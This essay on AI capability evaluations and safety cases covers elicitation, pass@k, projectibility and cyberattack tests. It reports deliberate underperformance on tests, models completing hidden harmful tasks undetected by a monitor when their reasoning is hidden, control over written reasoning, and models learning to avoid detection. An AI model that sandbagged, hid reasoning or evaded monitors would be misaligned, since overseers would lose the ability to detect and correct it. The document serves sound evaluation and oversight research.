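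Software can also compensate for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count such workarounds, but anyone arguing that a system is safe has to, because an attacker will use any workaround that works. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but that would be weak protection against a harm if good notes could replace the missing memory.

New software can also appear long after the tests. When OpenAI changed two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled. At METR's fastest rate, a time horizon of 4 hours would grow to 32 hours in nine months. If a new harness tripled the 4-hour horizon to 12 hours, the remaining growth would take only about four months. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend either a margin large enough to cover such advances or continued monitoring with the option of withdrawing the system.

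Weak elicitation is especially tempting here because the developer benefits from a low score. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly. Both papers recommend *supervised fine-tuning*, in which testers train the system on examples of people completing the proxy tasks, to guard against poor prompting and deliberate underperformance. If the system still fails after this training, it probably lacks the ability.

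Fine-tuning can miss abilities too. There may be too few examples, or they may teach an approach that doesn't suit the system when another would work. A government might have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when the method is reliable. They also suggest that regulators pay independent experts to write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, and read it alongside the developer's safety case.

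Confidence in the whole argument can be much lower than confidence in its parts. A developer might be 90% sure of each of four claims: the list of routes is complete, the proxy tasks are suitable, the elicitation was good enough, and nothing important will change before the next test. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That is far too low for an argument that is the only protection against a catastrophe, even though someone would still have to attempt the harm and succeed for a mistaken claim to lead to one.

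### What has to replace the argument

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence for today's weaker systems but expect them to be of little use for very capable ones. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, likewise expected early safety cases to rely on systems lacking dangerous abilities, and warned that developers need alternatives before systems cross dangerous thresholds.

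The most immediate alternative is a *control* argument, that the system can't cause the harm while certain restrictions are in place. In the diamond example, the robber is now an adult but in jail. Anthropic already relies on restrictions for CB-1 and for some cyber risks. It offers one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved users. Evaluators then have to test whether anyone can get round the restrictions, so they still need to look for routes to the harm and get the system to perform as well as it can.

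Some of these restrictions depend on other abilities remaining weak. Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a hidden, harmful task without a monitoring program noticing. Opus 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but on one test it succeeded 49% of the time when the monitor could not. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning, which is weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

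A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system won't cause the harm even though it could. It needs evidence of how the system behaves when it has a chance to do damage, and good behaviour in tests may not be enough. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Clymer and colleagues' last option is *deference*, or relying on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. In 2024 they thought AI systems were far from credible enough for this.

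Safeguards take time to build and test, so the developer has to start while the gap still exists. If the work takes six months and horizons double every 89 days, it should start when two doublings remain, which is at a horizon of 8 hours for a harm that requires 32-hour tasks. Because of measurement error, a system with an estimated horizon of 4 hours may already have a true horizon of 8.

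## When a narrow gap is mistaken for general weakness

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. Around the same time, it took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model was too weak to carry out a long attack.

### What the two results show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulated network because most security exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

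In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 finished three of ten runs, which shows that it can sometimes complete a long plan without human help. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had only one try at each, it would have to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its runs (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). It can retry steps, so its real success rate per step may be lower. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate, and the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

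The result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could attack a well-defended company. The network is small, and the model starts with access to it. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but reports complete runs of it only for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with ARC Prize's standard harness, so it earned almost no credit for working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. We can't tell from this score how the model would have done with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, or on a task whose goal someone had explained.

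ARC Prize argues that its games require the same skills as real-world tasks, including exploring, testing theories and recovering from mistakes. The attack test is only a simulation, but GPT-5.5's success on it suggests that some long and difficult tasks require these skills much less than the games do.

### A task may not need the missing ability

One plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5 already knew a lot about computer networks. People have written many manuals and forum posts about them, and when a command fails, the computer usually returns an error message in words. A model attacking a network may therefore seldom have to work out from scratch what an action does. ARC Prize deliberately removed this kind of help from its games.

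AISI could test this explanation by building a network that runs invented software with undocumented commands. If GPT-5.5's success rate fell sharply on it, the gap ARC-AGI-3 revealed would matter for attacks on unusual systems, though still not for attacks on ordinary ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues think some kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. One is "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as energy grids. GPT-5.5's runs on a small, undefended network fall well short of that. But a system could meet the definition and still lose most of the points for hearing, vision and speed on the researchers' own AGI scale.

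Another kind on their list is an AI that can do all of AI research and development without people. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, likewise thinks such a system could arrive before one that can do most other jobs, and puts the chance of it before 2029 at about 25%. He also lists many tasks at which AI systems in 2026 were still worse than almost anyone. They couldn't pilot a drone, organise a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or reliably run a vending machine while someone tried to cheat them.

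AI research requires managing projects that last more than a couple of days, which is why the bathroom example is on Todd's list, but it doesn't require flying a drone. The gap in managing longer projects is therefore a reason to expect automated research later, while the drone gap is irrelevant. Counting the gaps would give both the same weight.

Even when a task normally needs the missing ability, a tool or another ability may compensate. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes while playing ARC-AGI-3. In one game it recorded the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it. A model that can keep such notes has less need to hold the whole situation in mind.

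### Cheap attempts and larger budgets

People often describe a system as unable to do something when it usually fails. That is good enough for an employer, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 5% success rate, 60 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). An attacker using GPT-5.5 would need nine attempts for the same chance if its true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, and 42 if it is 7%.

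The formula can badly overstate the danger when the 5% is an average over many tasks, because some tasks may be far harder than others. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) accounts for this by modeling how the success rate varies across questions with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In each row of the table, the average success rate on a single attempt is 5%.

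| How the success rate varies | Tasks solved at least once in 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 95% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5, so that half the tasks have rates below 2.4% | 63% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% |
| 100% on one task in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% |

An evaluator who has run each task only once can't tell these cases apart. Running each task several times helps, and it also shows which tasks a system can do reliably and which only occasionally. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the Grok model completed 20 tasks at least once but only one every time. The Opus model completed 17 at least once and six every time. A bank should prefer Opus, but someone who needs only one success might do slightly better with Grok.

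*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with repeated attempts, success rates on hard mathematics and programming tasks can climb quickly to nearly 100%, so both companies and regulators need to predict them. But the person making the attempts has to recognise a success, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but hard with a medical diagnosis.

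McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show the effect of this feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Scores rose on all five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scores rose 25.2 percentage points when the models were told after each submission whether it was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. On a medical benchmark, models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

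Failed attempts also have consequences for real attackers that these tests leave out. A defender who notices the third attempt may block the other 57, so the attempts are no longer independent. Repetition is most worrying where failures go unnoticed, for example when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target.

A single attempt may fail because it ends too soon. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of security exercises so it can compare models over time. With this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six exercises that would take an expert more than eight hours on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

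Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by about 12 points on average, although they used only 12 of its problems. On the medical benchmark, a far larger budget increase added less than one point. Newer models tended to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest systems can do.

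### Gaps that close before anyone reacts

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected version. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own figure of 98%.

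The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the corrections could explain part of the rise. If 42% of Tier 4's problems had errors, the same share as in FrontierMath as a whole, and nobody could have got credit for any of them, then a score of 5% on the original set would be about 9% on the problems without errors. Even on these assumptions, the corrections explain very little of the increase.

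A government that looked at the 5% in July 2025 might reasonably have decided that AI couldn't do research-level mathematics and that rules for such systems could wait. Even if it had started work on the rules immediately and taken 18 months, they would have come into force in January 2027, four months after the gap closed.

AISI's results on Cooling Tower, a test that involves attacking a simulated industrial site, show that a gap can close without a new model. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model couldn't complete the attack. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A later version of the same model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

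Estimates of the pace also go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI says it is too early to tell whether they mark a new one.

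Not every gap closes within a year or so, but people are more likely to remember the ones that do, so these examples may be unrepresentative. GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and tests of continual learning in 2026 still found plenty of room for improvement. Some well-known researchers think we can learn more about AI systems from such persistent gaps than from their rapidly rising scores.

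### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has long argued that AI systems do well on tests but lack the robust understanding needed to cope with unfamiliar situations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and is especially pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has recommended for nearly a decade. But he says nobody knows how robust this ability is, which he regards as the key question. He expects Astra to do best where software can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended work.

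Marcus later estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten AGI criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The list has no official standing, but it makes his position easier to check.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the whole approach. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text won't learn how the physical world works. He also argues that language models lack lasting memory and can't really plan. If he is right, the gaps have a common cause that larger models won't remove. In September 2026, he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

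Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, is less pessimistic about the approach but expects it to take time. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI agents couldn't yet learn continually or use computers well enough to work like an employee. He added that with self-driving cars, getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and so did getting from 99% to 99.9%. A convincing demonstration may therefore come early in the work. Karpathy gave the interview before Astra came out.

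These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon be able to do every job. Repeated failures of one kind, across several generations of models, are better evidence of a basic limitation than any single low score. Recent results count somewhat against LeCun's explanation, since ARC-AGI-3 requires planning, among other things, and Astra played it almost perfectly with one harness. But the benchmark's games have fixed rules, so this result doesn't answer Marcus's doubts about open-ended work.

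The sceptics' reasons are much less reassuring about particular dangers. Karpathy's point about reliability matters a lot to a company that wants to replace staff, but an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time doesn't need 99.9% reliability. LeCun's claim is about reaching human-level intelligence, and GPT-5.5 completed the network attack without it. Marcus writes that, without a better idea of how Astra works, he is less confident about both what it can't do and what new risks it may bring.

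Forecasts of AGI should be read with the same care. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one persistent gap could delay it by decades even if AI became extremely capable at almost everything else.

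The institute also says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This should worry someone planning for a specific danger, especially if the benchmark closely resembles that danger. A sceptic could still argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress, so an expert may be wrong about the scores but right about AGI.

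### Strengths that don't carry over

The sceptics are right that people read too much into high scores. On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión points out that he gave no definition or further evidence. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had already suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced Astra's most widely quoted score, disagreed.

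Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools looked up their answers in trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that products from both companies hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses this case to explain *projectibility*, which is whether evidence from observed cases supports a particular claim about unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits the theory that emeralds are green, but also the theory that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two theories disagree about emeralds first examined from that date on, but the observations so far can't show which theory is right.

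A low score can also have several explanations. GPT-5.5 may have scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 because it is bad at everything unfamiliar, because it is bad at discovering unstated goals, or because it plays badly when the harness discards its reasoning. All three give reason to expect failure on more ARC-AGI-3 games in the same harness, but only the first gives much reason to expect failure in a network attack.

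Reynolds recommends writing down the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period for both the evidence and the claim. Wherever they differ, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter. His examples involve high scores, but the comparison works just as well for GPT-5.5's low score.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5.5 in ARC Prize's standard harness | GPT-5.5 with access to a network |
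| Cases | Private games without instructions | One simulated company network |
| Conditions | The player has to discover the goal | The goal is an attack; no defenders; up to 100 million tokens |
| Outcome | Levels completed, with more credit for using fewer actions | Steps completed, out of 32 |
| Period | Spring 2026 | Spring 2026 |

The two results come from the same period but otherwise don't match. Results for many models on both tests could help to fill the gap if the models that did badly at the games also did badly at the attack. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from spring 2026 are no use for this because they were all too close to zero to predict which models would do well at something else. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, at 0.50%, and completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps.

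Even when the descriptions match, two sound results may not together support a third. Suppose two legal research systems each draft 100 memos, which lawyers then check. System A has the higher benchmark score and makes 10 errors, while system B makes 40. The lawyers catch 80% of the errors overall, catching every invented citation and missing every omitted case. If 8 of A's errors and 2 of B's are omissions, A's final memos contain 8 errors and B's contain 2, so A's are worse despite its higher benchmark score. Applying the 80% catch rate to each system would have wrongly predicted 2 remaining errors for A and 8 for B.

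According to Reynolds, a benchmark score can support a claim about further questions written under the same rules if the evaluator has held back whole types of question and checked for contamination. Claims about a different kind of task, a later version of the model or a new workplace each need their own evidence. Testing more domains doesn't remove this requirement. A system could pass tests in law, mathematics and coding because all three use short, self-contained questions.

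It is often better to test the task itself than to infer performance from a benchmark. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because the direct result replaces the inference. AISI's test does this for attacks on small, undefended networks. Once GPT-5.5 has completed such an attack, its score at unfamiliar games is no longer a reason to think it can't. Neither result is a reliable guide to attacks on well-defended networks, and AISI is building tests with active defences.

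### Questions to ask when someone says an AI "still cannot" do something

- Which version of the system failed, and when? A claim about "AI" may rest on a model that its developer has since replaced.
- What harness, tools and token budget did it have? A failure under a tight limit may disappear when the limit does, as it did for GPT-5.5 on AISI's longest exercises.
- How many times did it try? If it failed once, its true success rate could still be 50%.
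- Does "cannot" mean that it never succeeds or that it doesn't always succeed? An employer may treat these as the same, but a security team shouldn't.
- Can most people do it? If they can't, the failure says little about how the system compares with them.
- Does the job or danger under discussion need this ability, and could a tool, a person or another ability supply it?
- Has anyone tested that job or danger directly? If so, the direct result should usually count for more than the gap.
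- How did earlier versions do, and when will someone test the next one? A score that has stayed at zero for three years and one that has doubled twice since January call for different plans.
- What result would change the speaker's mind? A written list, such as the one by Marcus and Brundage, lets other people check each new model against the same standard.
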